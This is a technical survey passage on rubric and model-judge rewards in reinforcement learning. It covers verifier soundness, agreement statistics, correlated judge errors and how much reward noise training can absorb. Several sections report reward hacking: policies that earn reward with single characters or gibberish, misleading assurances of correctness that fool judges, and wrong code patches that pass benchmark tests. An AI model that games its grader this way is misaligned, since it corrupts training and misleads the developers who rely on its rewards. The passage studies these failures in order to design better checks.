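$$\hat{r} - r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,(\hat{c}_j - c_j)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Each difference between the judge's verdict and the correct one is +1 if the judge credits a criterion that the response fails, −1 if it misses one that the response meets, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the formula keeps the total of these differences small, or stops it from growing as the policy drifts towards responses that earn false credit. In RLVR, the function in the formula is the program that runs, so the computed reward always matches the formula. A rubric whose only item is "The final answer is 408" has the same formula, but if a model judge applies it, that match is no longer guaranteed.

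Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more careful claim in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Their method, which trains models on questions about images, reduces to RLVR only if a program can check every criterion. In their single-criterion case, ordinary code must also extract the answer from the response, which a language model does in the rest of their system.

### What becomes of each guarantee

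No developer can guarantee that a model judge is sound, because nobody can test it on every text a policy might write. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. A sample of honest attempts would be unlikely to include such a response.

Asking the judge again does not restore soundness. Repetition helps in an interactive proof because the bound on error holds for every wrong answer, but a judge's error rate varies from one wrong response to another. If a judge passes a particular wrong response in 95 percent of readings, its average score over 25 readings will still be about 0.95. Averaging reduces noise but leaves the errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

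Noise in the judge's verdicts is a separate problem. A program run twice on the same answer in the same environment should return the same verdict, but a judge that samples its reasoning may not, which is why Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 scores. Suppose two of the four responses in a group are identical, and the judge passes one copy and fails the other. If it also passes one of the remaining two, the copies get advantages of +1 and −1, so their updates cancel and the policy learns nothing from either. A developer can make verdicts largely repeatable by fixing the model and the prompt and turning off random sampling. But then a response that wrongly passes will pass every time, and training can reinforce it more reliably.

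A checker should also be independent of what it checks. A sudoku program can't share the solver's misunderstanding of the puzzle. A model judge is usually trained on much of the same text as the policy, and the judge used by Goel and colleagues was a frozen copy of the policy. If both models have learned the same false claim about a drug, the judge will credit the mistake. Adding judges provides limited help. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes.

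Independence can come instead from information that neither model has. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls this privileged information, and its main examples are answer keys and test suites. It argues that checking the answer to a competition problem without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. If so, RLVR in mathematics is reliable as much because of the key as because of the program. A rubric based on a reference answer or a finished paper also adds privileged information. A rubric that a model writes from the prompt alone adds none, though it may still help because some of the judge's thinking is done in advance. That could explain why rubrics written without reference answers raised HealthBench scores in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

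A score of 1 from a sound arithmetic checker means the answer is right, while a full score from a judge means only that the judge credited every item. In the bicarbonate example, a response with the wrong dose scored 0.655, the same as one with the right dose.

Some criteria may not have a correct verdict. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric criteria as "objectively gradable". In the study, two practising investment bankers judged 2,464 criteria on 24 pieces of work, such as spreadsheets and presentations. They agreed on 92.1 percent (a kappa of 0.82), which is high but left about 195 disagreements, or eight per piece of work, for a senior reviewer to settle. Some were probably slips, which a better judge could avoid. If others arose because competent bankers read the criterion differently, even a better judge could only choose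 one of the readings.

A rubric can cover more of a response than an exact check. A program could compare the recommended dose of bicarbonate with 150 milliequivalents, but it could not tell whether the response explains why the first dose is only a partial correction. A rubric can reward both the dose and the explanation. But the policy can still sacrifice anything the rubric omits without losing reward. In the study by Goel and colleagues, research plans became more thorough, but experts found them less feasible. A check on final answers leaves out more, since it ignores the reasoning altogether, but the gaps in a rubric are harder to notice because a list of 7 to 20 criteria can look complete.

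### Exact checks were never exact

Defenders of rubrics can reply that the programs developers use to check mathematics and code are not sound and complete either, so moving to a judge may give up less than this comparison suggests.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular programs that check answers to math problems against a reference answer. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training collections and had GPT-4o decide which responses matched the reference. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at least 99 percent of the answers that each program passed were right (its precision), but each program passed an average of 86 to 93 percent of the right answers (its recall). The right answers they rejected included 45° where the reference was π/4.

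Recall was lower on harder and more varied material, at 0.78 to 0.88 on one challenging mathematics collection and 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. It was also lower for strong reasoning models than for weaker ones, because strong models solve problems whose answers can take many forms. An exact check can therefore get worse as the policy improves. These figures rely on a model judge, GPT-4o, which agreed closely with two human annotators (kappa of 0.93).

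In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured checkers' errors without a judge by rewriting reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one software library disagreed on half of the rewrites. Most of the failures had mundane causes. In one default configuration, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93 percent of the failures on answer forms that the checker was supposed to handle.

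Gupta and Joshi report that one checker in the same audit wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, presumably because it allows for rounding. A checker with this flaw can still have a precision of 0.99, since models rarely miss a large number by exactly one unless something rewards them for it.

Test suites more often err by passing wrong answers, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Gupta and Joshi report that when Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9 percent. Rajan (2026) came closer to testing soundness by deliberately searching for wrong answers that would pass. The search used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a model must change a project's code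 so that hidden tests pass. On 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a change that was known to be wrong and still passed.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82. That is at least 16 percent of the benchmark, although the audit gives no rate for the other 362 problems.

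In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the problem's tests come from a code change that fixed three.

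Faults like these also change what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. A pass on such a task counts as a success in the benchmark score, but it is better evidence that the model has seen the solution than that it can write one.

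Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of its tests were too strict, and others passed incomplete fixes.

Formal proof comes closest to strict verification, but a proof checker such as Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Suppose a careless author asks for a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 17. Lean will accept such a proof, because no such primes exist and any claim about all of them is therefore true. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five benchmarks of formal mathematics and, as Gupta and Joshi report, recorded 4,833 findings, 398 of them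 mechanically proven. The problems ranged from empty statements like this one to statements that are impossible to prove.

Automatically translating ordinary answers into formal statements adds another source of error, which even a perfect proof checker can't make up for. Gupta and Joshi give a precision of 84.5 percent for a system by Chen and colleagues (2026) that translates answers before proving them. That is well below the 99 percent that Huang and colleagues measured for simple answer comparison, though on different problems.

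### Models that compare a response with a reference answer

A model that checks whether a response agrees with the reference answer is a middle option between a program and a rubric judge. It doesn't have to solve the problem, only recognize, for instance, that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Gunjal and colleagues use GPT-4o this way in their multiple-choice science test, to look for the chosen option in a response when a program can't find it. The test therefore still involves some model judgement, though there is little room for error in recognizing an option.

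Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by running the program first and showing the model only the answers that the program rejected. With a small model that other researchers had trained to judge answers, recall on the challenging mathematics collection rose from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell from 0.99 to 0.98. In a training experiment, the judge was a model of similar size without that specialized training. The resulting policy averaged 57.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent for a policy trained with the program alone.

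They then trained their own verifier, which became more accurate on labelled examples but failed as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier marked these as equivalent to the reference answer. The verifier was given the reference answer every time, so access to one does not by itself stop a judge from accepting wrong answers.

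The weakness varies widely between models. The team tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of bogus answer. Their own verifier accepted 29.5 percent of the empty symbols, while a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 0.4 percent. xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted 0.2 percent and showed no sign of exploitation when they trained a policy with it. The untrained model from the successful experiment accepted 23.6 percent. The researchers suspect that training with it succeeded only because the policy was too weak to discover the flaw.

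| Property | Program with a reference answer | Model with a reference answer | Model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Close on ordinary answers, with some known gaps | Often close on ordinary answers, poor under attack for some models | No guarantee for any criterion |
| Same verdict on every run | Yes, in a fixed configuration | Only with a fixed model, prompt and sampling method | Only with a fixed model, prompt and sampling method |
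| Independence from the policy | Yes | The reference is independent, the model may not be | Depends on who wrote the rubric, from what, and on the judge |
| Meaning of a full score | The answer matches the reference | The model finds the two equivalent | The model credits every item |
| Coverage | The final answer | The final answer | Whatever the rubric lists |

The middle column describes short answers. Two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence, so a model that compares an essay with a reference essay needs criteria, written or unwritten, for deciding which differences matter. This makes it much like a rubric judge.

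### A wrong check and a wrong specification

How far the reply succeeds depends on the kind of error. A check is wrong if it doesn't follow its specification, as when a program that should test whether two numbers are equal rejects 0.5 because the reference has 1/2. The specification itself is wrong if following it perfectly would still reward the wrong thing, as with the theorem about even primes. Gupta and Joshi draw this distinction for rubrics and note that a better judge fixes only the first kind of error.

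The reply holds for specifications. The hidden test requires a function called `get_annotation` because the original programmer chose that name, and the bicarbonate rubric requires 150 milliequivalents because its reference answer used that amount. In both cases, someone turned one good solution into a requirement for every solution. Even with exact checks, it can be unclear where such a fault lies. In its first audit, OpenAI attributed the fault to "wide" tests that checked features the description omitted, but in its second, it classified the same fault under "underspecified prompts".

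The reply is only partly right about the checks themselves. When a program gives a wrong verdict, somebody can find the cause. Xin traced most of one checker's failures to spaces and punctuation, so a programmer could change how the checker handles them and run the same rewrites again to confirm the fix. The fix would also cover answers of that form that no policy has written yet. A developer who catches a judge crediting a bad explanation can reword the criterion or retrain the judge, but neither step guarantees that the judge will reject the next bad explanation. Retraining can even make a judge easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained a verifier that was more accurate than the model they started from, but misleading opening phrases, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, fooled it 35 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for the original model.

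The difficulty would remain even with better judges. Apart from criteria that could be automated but haven't been, those left to a judge are hard to specify exactly. For example, nobody can state in full what counts as explaining why a first dose is only a partial correction. If someone could, they could write a program to check for it, and the criterion would no longer need a judge.

Repairing an exact check is often slow and expensive, and may not work. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair, and selecting its 500 problems took three expert reviews of each of 1,699 candidates. Gupta and Joshi also report Rajan's finding that 61.9 percent of replacement tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. A careful judge may therefore give better rewards than a neglected test suite. A model that compares answers is worth considering for general science questions,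 where the programs rejected about half of the right answers. But a developer who relies on a judge gives up the prospect of finding an error's cause and removing it permanently.

### What "semi-verifiable" concedes

Researchers have several names for tasks that fall between exact checking and free judgement. Dücker and colleagues write about "semi-verifiable domains" where judgement is required. The term makes clear that no program can do all the grading, but it covers a whole field at once and obscures how much the criteria within that field differ. In the banking tasks, 16.2 percent of the criteria mainly concern whether a figure matches its source, which a program could often test, and 16.5 percent concern visual presentation and style. It is also hard to call the criteria objectively gradable when two of the nine types of check that the researchers identify require knowledge that the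 criterion's text does not supply, such as accounting conventions.

Yu and colleagues call such tasks "partially verifiable" and their approach "criterion-level verification". A program checks criteria that concern a definite value, such as a time or a position in an image, and a judge handles the rest, which they call fuzzy criteria. These terms make it clearer which marks are judgements. The researchers also forbid disguising a judgement as a program's check. For example, a rubric may not ask a model whether the response correctly describes a man's hat and position, and then have a program confirm that the model said yes.

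Even their verifiable criteria depend partly on a language model, which finds the relevant value in the response before the program tests it. They hide the target value from this model so that the model can't copy it. In three comparisons on the same training data, the method's average over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than RLVR's. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a developer can add judged criteria without giving up exact checks where they exist.

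The subtitle of the paper by Gunjal and colleagues, "Reinforcement Learning Beyond Verifiable Domains", is the largest concession, because it places the tasks outside verification altogether. But the paper's claim to subsume RLVR makes the two methods sound more alike than they are.

### Prover-verifier games

A developer can keep a weak checker and try to make answers easier for it to check. Prover-verifier games are meant to achieve through training what interactive proofs achieve with random questions. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A stronger model, the prover, is rewarded for producing solutions that the verifier accepts, which must be correct when it plays a helpful role and wrong when it plays a deceptive one. The developer then retrains the verifier on the deceptive solutions and repeats the process.

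If the game works, the verifier becomes harder to fool and the helpful prover learns to write solutions whose steps a weak reader can follow. The prover has to convince the verifier, which can reject any argument it can't follow. This is easier for the verifier than judging every possible argument correctly.

This game gives weaker assurance than an interactive proof. The verifier was trained only against the deceptive solutions its training partner found, and a stronger or different prover may find others. The game also requires knowing whether each solution is correct, both to train the verifier and to reward the two roles, so it is easiest to run on problems with an answer key. For a legal argument or a research plan, the developer would first need a reliable way to tell good work from persuasive bad work.

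## How often do model judges reach the right verdict?

To test a model judge, researchers have experts grade the same responses with the same rubric, then compare the experts' verdicts with the judge's. This shows how often the judge applies the rubric as the experts do, but not whether the rubric has the right criteria, because the experts and the judge both use it.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts on which the judge matches the experts. It misleads when most criteria are met. BankerVerifierBench, the collection of banking verdicts that Dücker and colleagues assembled, has 2,464 criteria, and the experts marked 66.3 percent of them as met in their final labels. A judge that marked every criterion as met would therefore be 66.3 percent accurate, but it would be useless as a source of reward, because every response would get full marks and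 the policy would learn nothing.

F1 exposes such a judge. Dücker and colleagues compute it for unmet criteria. Precision (P) is the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right, recall (R) is the share of unmet criteria that the judge finds, and F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A judge that marks every criterion as met finds no unmet criteria, so its F1 is 0. But a judge can still get an F1 of 0.504 without evaluating anything, by marking every criterion as unmet, which gives it perfect recall and a precision of 0.337.

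Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each marker gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. The two bankers in the study agreed on 92.1 percent of criteria. If each marked about 66.3 percent as met, they would agree by chance on 0.663² + 0.337², or 55.3 percent. Kappa is then (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) = 0.82.

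Youden's index, or J, is the share of met criteria that the judge credits minus the share of unmet criteria that it credits. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The table applies all four measures to a judge that marks every criterion as met and to two of the graders that Dücker and colleagues tested. The kappa and J values are calculated from the error counts in their study.

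| Judge | Accuracy | F1 on unmet criteria | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything as met | 66.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 81.5% | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gandalf | 90.8% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Agent-as-a-Judge is 81.5 percent accurate, but it wrongly passes 36 percent of the criteria that the work fails to meet, compared with 14 percent for Gandalf.

### Grading work with and without opening the files

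The banking tasks are hard to grade. Each one takes a banker five hours on average and produces spreadsheets, slides or documents, and the typical rubric has about 100 criteria. Dücker and colleagues had two AI models do 12 tasks each, then compared four automatic graders, including their own, Gandalf. They also tested the graders on 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar or contacting people. All the graders in the table used the same underlying model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

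| Grader | What it works from | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The files themselves, with tools it can use in any order | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Autorubric | A record of the AI model's actions, without the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, read through a preset workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% |

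A judge that can open the files can see evidence that a text copy leaves out. For example, a criterion may require a spreadsheet total to come from a formula that updates, but the cell can show the right total because somebody typed it in. Extracting the text can remove the formula, along with the layout of a slide. Autorubric had a similar problem. It made few mistakes about whether a figure was correct (5.9 percent), since the record shows the model writing the figure, but more about visual presentation (17.0 percent), which depends on how the finished page looks.

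This explanation accounts for less of the results on the banking tasks than one might expect. Gandalf's F1 on unmet criteria was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852, a difference that could be due to chance. Gandalf misjudged visual presentation 16.1 percent of the time and Archipelago 16.2 percent. Gandalf's clearest advantage was cost, at less than $10 for one pass through all 24 tasks, compared with about $47 for Archipelago. But when both graders used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Gandalf's F1 was 0.892 and Archipelago's was 0.765.

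The case for tools is stronger on the assistant tasks, where many criteria concern whether something happened, such as whether the AI model sent a message. Gandalf could query the messaging and calendar applications, while Archipelago relied on a snapshot and wrongly rejected far more criteria.

Agent-as-a-Judge also reads the files but did worst on the banking work, so access to them is not enough. Dücker and colleagues argue that a grader should choose its next step based on what it finds. Gandalf and RewardKit, which another team developed at about the same time, both work this way, and their F1 scores were within 0.012 of each other with each of four models. That supports the argument, but the study compares whole systems, so it can't isolate the effect of one design choice. Removing Gandalf's market-data tools and written banking guidance made no measurable difference to F1, probably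 because the files already contained the needed data and many criteria state the expected value.

Two judges with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of mistakes. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6.1-Sol inside Gandalf lowered F1 only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.849. But the judge wrongly credited about 22 unmet criteria per pass, down from 115, and wrongly rejected about 266 met criteria, up from 111. As a source of reward, the Gemini version would more often reinforce bad work, while the GPT version would more often withhold credit from good work. F1 doesn't distinguish these errors, so a developer choosing a training judge needs to see both counts.

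### Judges that researchers use for training

Gandalf is built for checking files, but most rubric training so far has used a single model that reads a text response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares seven candidate judges of this kind. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model they later trained, answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They then compared each candidate's verdicts on the answers with the majority vote of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

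| Judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly rejected, medical | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
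| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The weakest two matter because researchers have used models like them as judges in training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, and on science questions its verdicts differed from those of the stronger models on about one criterion in four. Goel and colleagues used a Qwen3 model the same size as the one in the last row, which helps explain why they told their judge to look for weaknesses before grading.

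The three figures for each subject add up to 100, apart from rounding, so the errors are shares of all verdicts, although the paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates. Putting them straight into Youden's index (J) would wrongly give 1 − 0.371 − 0.010 = 0.62 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on medical criteria. The calculation should first divide the wrongly credited share by the share of criteria that are unmet, and the wrongly rejected share by the share that are met. If 30 percent of the criteria were met, the judge would be crediting 53 percent of the unmet ones and J would be 0.44. If half were met, it would be crediting 74 percent of the unmet ones and J would be 0.24.

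The table's other limitation is that models supplied the reference verdicts. The researchers compared models with human experts on a separate set of about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, covering responses from older models. They report macro-F1, the average of F1 on met criteria and F1 on unmet criteria. On the medical set, the three reference models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The results for science were similar.

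The human check confirms that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, but only by about four points. GPT-OSS-120B matches experts about as well as the reference models do, so its disagreements with those models aren't always errors. A score of 80 has to be judged against how well experts match each other. The researchers place it within the range of agreement between human graders reported for HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. This is reassuring about the judges, but it also means that physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion.

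A test on real examination answers gave a less favorable result. *Autorubric* compares Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with those of human graders in a university chemistry course, on 819 decisions about whether a student's answer met a criterion. The model agreed with the graders 78.0 percent of the time, and 80.7 percent after seeing five graded examples. A much smaller, older model that other researchers had trained for this grading task reached 86.8 percent.

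### Position, length and self-preference

Some of a judge's errors are systematic, such as position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of model judges by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, is a standard reference for it. Researchers now routinely take steps to counter it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges that compare two responses see each pair in both orders, and the researchers average the scores. A judge that marks one response at a time may still be sensitive to the order of the options on a rating scale, so the Autorubric software shuffles them.

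Length bias is a tendency to favour long answers. A small test in *Autorubric* suggests that judges also often fail to notice padding. In 100 synthetic conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 70 percent of the answers that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long. A criterion that penalizes wordiness will do little if the judge rarely recognizes wordiness.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. It matters most when the judge and the policy are the same network, as in DeepSeek-V4. The evidence for it is less consistent. *Autorubric* offers a small check by comparing three research assistants, with Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. Both judges ranked Google's assistant above OpenAI's, but its lead was smaller with the Gemini judge (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the Claude judge (0.07).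 If the Gemini judge favoured its own family, a difference in the two judges' general strictness hid the effect.

The Gemini judge was much more lenient than the Claude judge, giving OpenAI's assistant a score of 0.77 rather than 0.62 for the same reports and criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5 percent of individual verdicts, for a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed roughly twice as often on criteria requiring critical analysis as on those requiring a list or more depth.

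Most judges err on the lenient side. In the table of training judges, all seven wrongly credited more criteria than they wrongly rejected. One exception is GPT-6.1-Sol in the banking study. Gupta and Joshi cite another, a reward model for mathematics that passed only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

How a judge is asked for its verdict also affects its errors. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that explain themselves before giving a verdict with judges that give the verdict first. Those that gave the verdict first credited more of the met criteria, but also more of the unmet ones. The researchers also asked each judge the same question five times, and scores from 0 to 10 were usually more stable than true-or-false verdicts. They did not find that the more accurate judge always trained the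 better policy.

Asking a judge for one overall rating adds another source of error. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's marks on individual criteria could explain its overall verdict. Some of the variation in verdicts remained unexplained because judges departed from the rubric. A developer who lets the judge combine the marks, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their most successful method, can't assume that the final score reflects the listed criteria.

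### Nine judges with two votes

Combining several judges can reduce errors if the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges were each right 80 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. The vote would be no better than a single judge if all nine made the same mistakes.

Kohli measured where real judges fall between these extremes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine frontier models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each item came with the answers of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that k correlated judges are worth:

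$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. In half of these shared mistakes, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

The formula also shows that a larger panel would help little. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand judges with this average correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Choosing judges that differ is more useful. The correlation between pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so the least similar pair was worth about 1.7 independent votes and the most similar about 1.2. These figures come from a task about the meaning of sentences, and the correlation may differ for rubric criteria.

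Correlated errors also make agreement between judges weaker evidence that they are right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* explains that common methods of combining votes assume independent errors, and that ignoring the correlation can produce wrong answers with high confidence. In the study of training judges, each of the three reference models agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. Some of that agreement may consist of shared mistakes, which only a comparison with human judgments could reveal.

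### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the response. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could count the judges' mistakes.

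According to Gupta and Joshi, as the models writing the solutions got stronger, the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent, while the share of right answers they accepted rose only slightly. If a judge accepted 90 percent of correct answers throughout, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and its verdicts would carry almost no information about the strongest model's answers. A weak model often makes errors that are easy to see, such as a slip in arithmetic, while a strong model may reach a wrong answer through a plausible argument with one bad step.

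Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent on the easiest quarter. So when a policy does solve a hard problem, which is rare, the judge may well mark the solution as wrong.

Using a stronger judge did not reliably help. Zhou and colleagues found that models better at solving problems are generally better at checking solutions, but this advantage mostly disappears when the problems are very easy or very hard, or when the model being judged is strong. In those cases, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than a 7-billion-parameter model. These judges had no answer key, so a judge with a rubric based on a reference answer should do better. The finding applies most directly to rubrics that a model writes from the prompt alone.

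### When experts disagree

A judge's score for agreement with experts always depends on how the researchers settled disagreements between the experts. In BankerVerifierBench, a senior reviewer settled the bankers' disagreements on roughly 195 criteria, so one banker counts as wrong on each. The average banker's error rate is therefore about 4 percent, if the reviewer seldom overruled both bankers, compared with 9.2 percent for Gandalf.

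The comparison favours the bankers, because the final labels come largely from their own verdicts. It also counts both careless mistakes and defensible readings of ambiguous criteria as errors. Gandalf and Archipelago are only about 27 criteria apart on the banking work, so their ranking might have reversed if the reviewer had decided some of the 195 disputed criteria differently, even with the same verdicts from both judges.

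Judges also do much worse on disputed criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite *RubricEval* (2026), in which 18 judges marked the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, ranged from 55.7 to 84.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. A judge can therefore be more than 90 percent accurate overall and still do little better than guessing on the criteria where its verdict matters most. Keeping every expert's verdict would let researchers see this. Kohli's data has 100 human answers per item, so a researcher can tell an item on which 95 people agreed from one on which 55 did.

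### Why a fixed test understates errors in training

Most of these tests use responses from models that were not trained against the judge being tested, but such training changes the responses a model writes.

Suppose a judge accepts every wrong response written in one style and rejects all other wrong responses. If that style makes up 10 percent of the wrong responses in a test, the measured false-positive rate is 10 percent. Training rewards the style, and once half of the policy's wrong responses use it, the rate is 50 percent, even though the judge has not changed. Even a large test with careful experts would give the wrong rate for the trained policy, because its responses differ from those in the test.

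Something similar happened when the researchers behind the table of training judges trained a medical policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The share of newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own responses at both the start and the end of training.

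## How much error in the reward can learning tolerate?

Policies have improved when trained with judges that get one verdict in five wrong. To explain this, Rad and colleagues show that if a verifier's errors are random, a policy can still learn to answer correctly as long as the verifier passes correct responses more often than wrong ones, which means that Youden's index, J, is above 0. But a model judge's errors are rarely random, and if a policy can learn to cause an error, training can fail even when J is high.

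### Why the sign of J decides the outcome

Take one prompt and a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0. It rejects a correct response with probability δ_FN and passes a wrong one with probability δ_FP. The expected reward is therefore 1 − δ_FN for a correct response and δ_FP for a wrong one, and the difference between them is J:

$$J = (1 - \delta_{FN}) - \delta_{FP}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the same number from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so only the division matters:

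$$E[A \mid \text{correct}] - E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}$$

Here p is the share of the policy's responses that are wrong. In a large group, the share of responses that pass is q = (1 − δ_FN) − Jp, and σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.2 and the false-negative rate is 0.1, so J is 0.7. If half of the responses are wrong, 55 percent pass and σ is about 0.497. A correct response has an expected advantage of (0.9 − 0.55) / 0.497 = +0.70, and a wrong one has (0.2 − 0.55) / 0.497 = −0.70. A perfect verifier would give them +1 and −1, so the noisy verifier pushes the policy in the same direction but only about 70 percent as hard.

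From this gap, Rad and colleagues derive how the share of wrong responses changes during training. With one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response, the equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy gives both correct and wrong responses. If J is above 0, wrong responses therefore die out. If J is 0, their share only drifts at random, and if J is below 0, they take over. The size of J affects the speed. The paper estimates that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

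The derivation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. The two error rates may change during training, but then the sign of J gives only the current direction of learning. The policy must also already give some correct responses, since the equation predicts no change when p is 1. Groups must be large and training steps small for averages to describe what happens.

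How much error learning can tolerate also depends on whether the developer penalizes the policy for drifting too far from the starting model, as the Tülu 3 team did. With such a penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward. If the verifier is less accurate, the policy gives more wrong responses at that point, and longer training doesn't remove them.

### Random errors on Python problems

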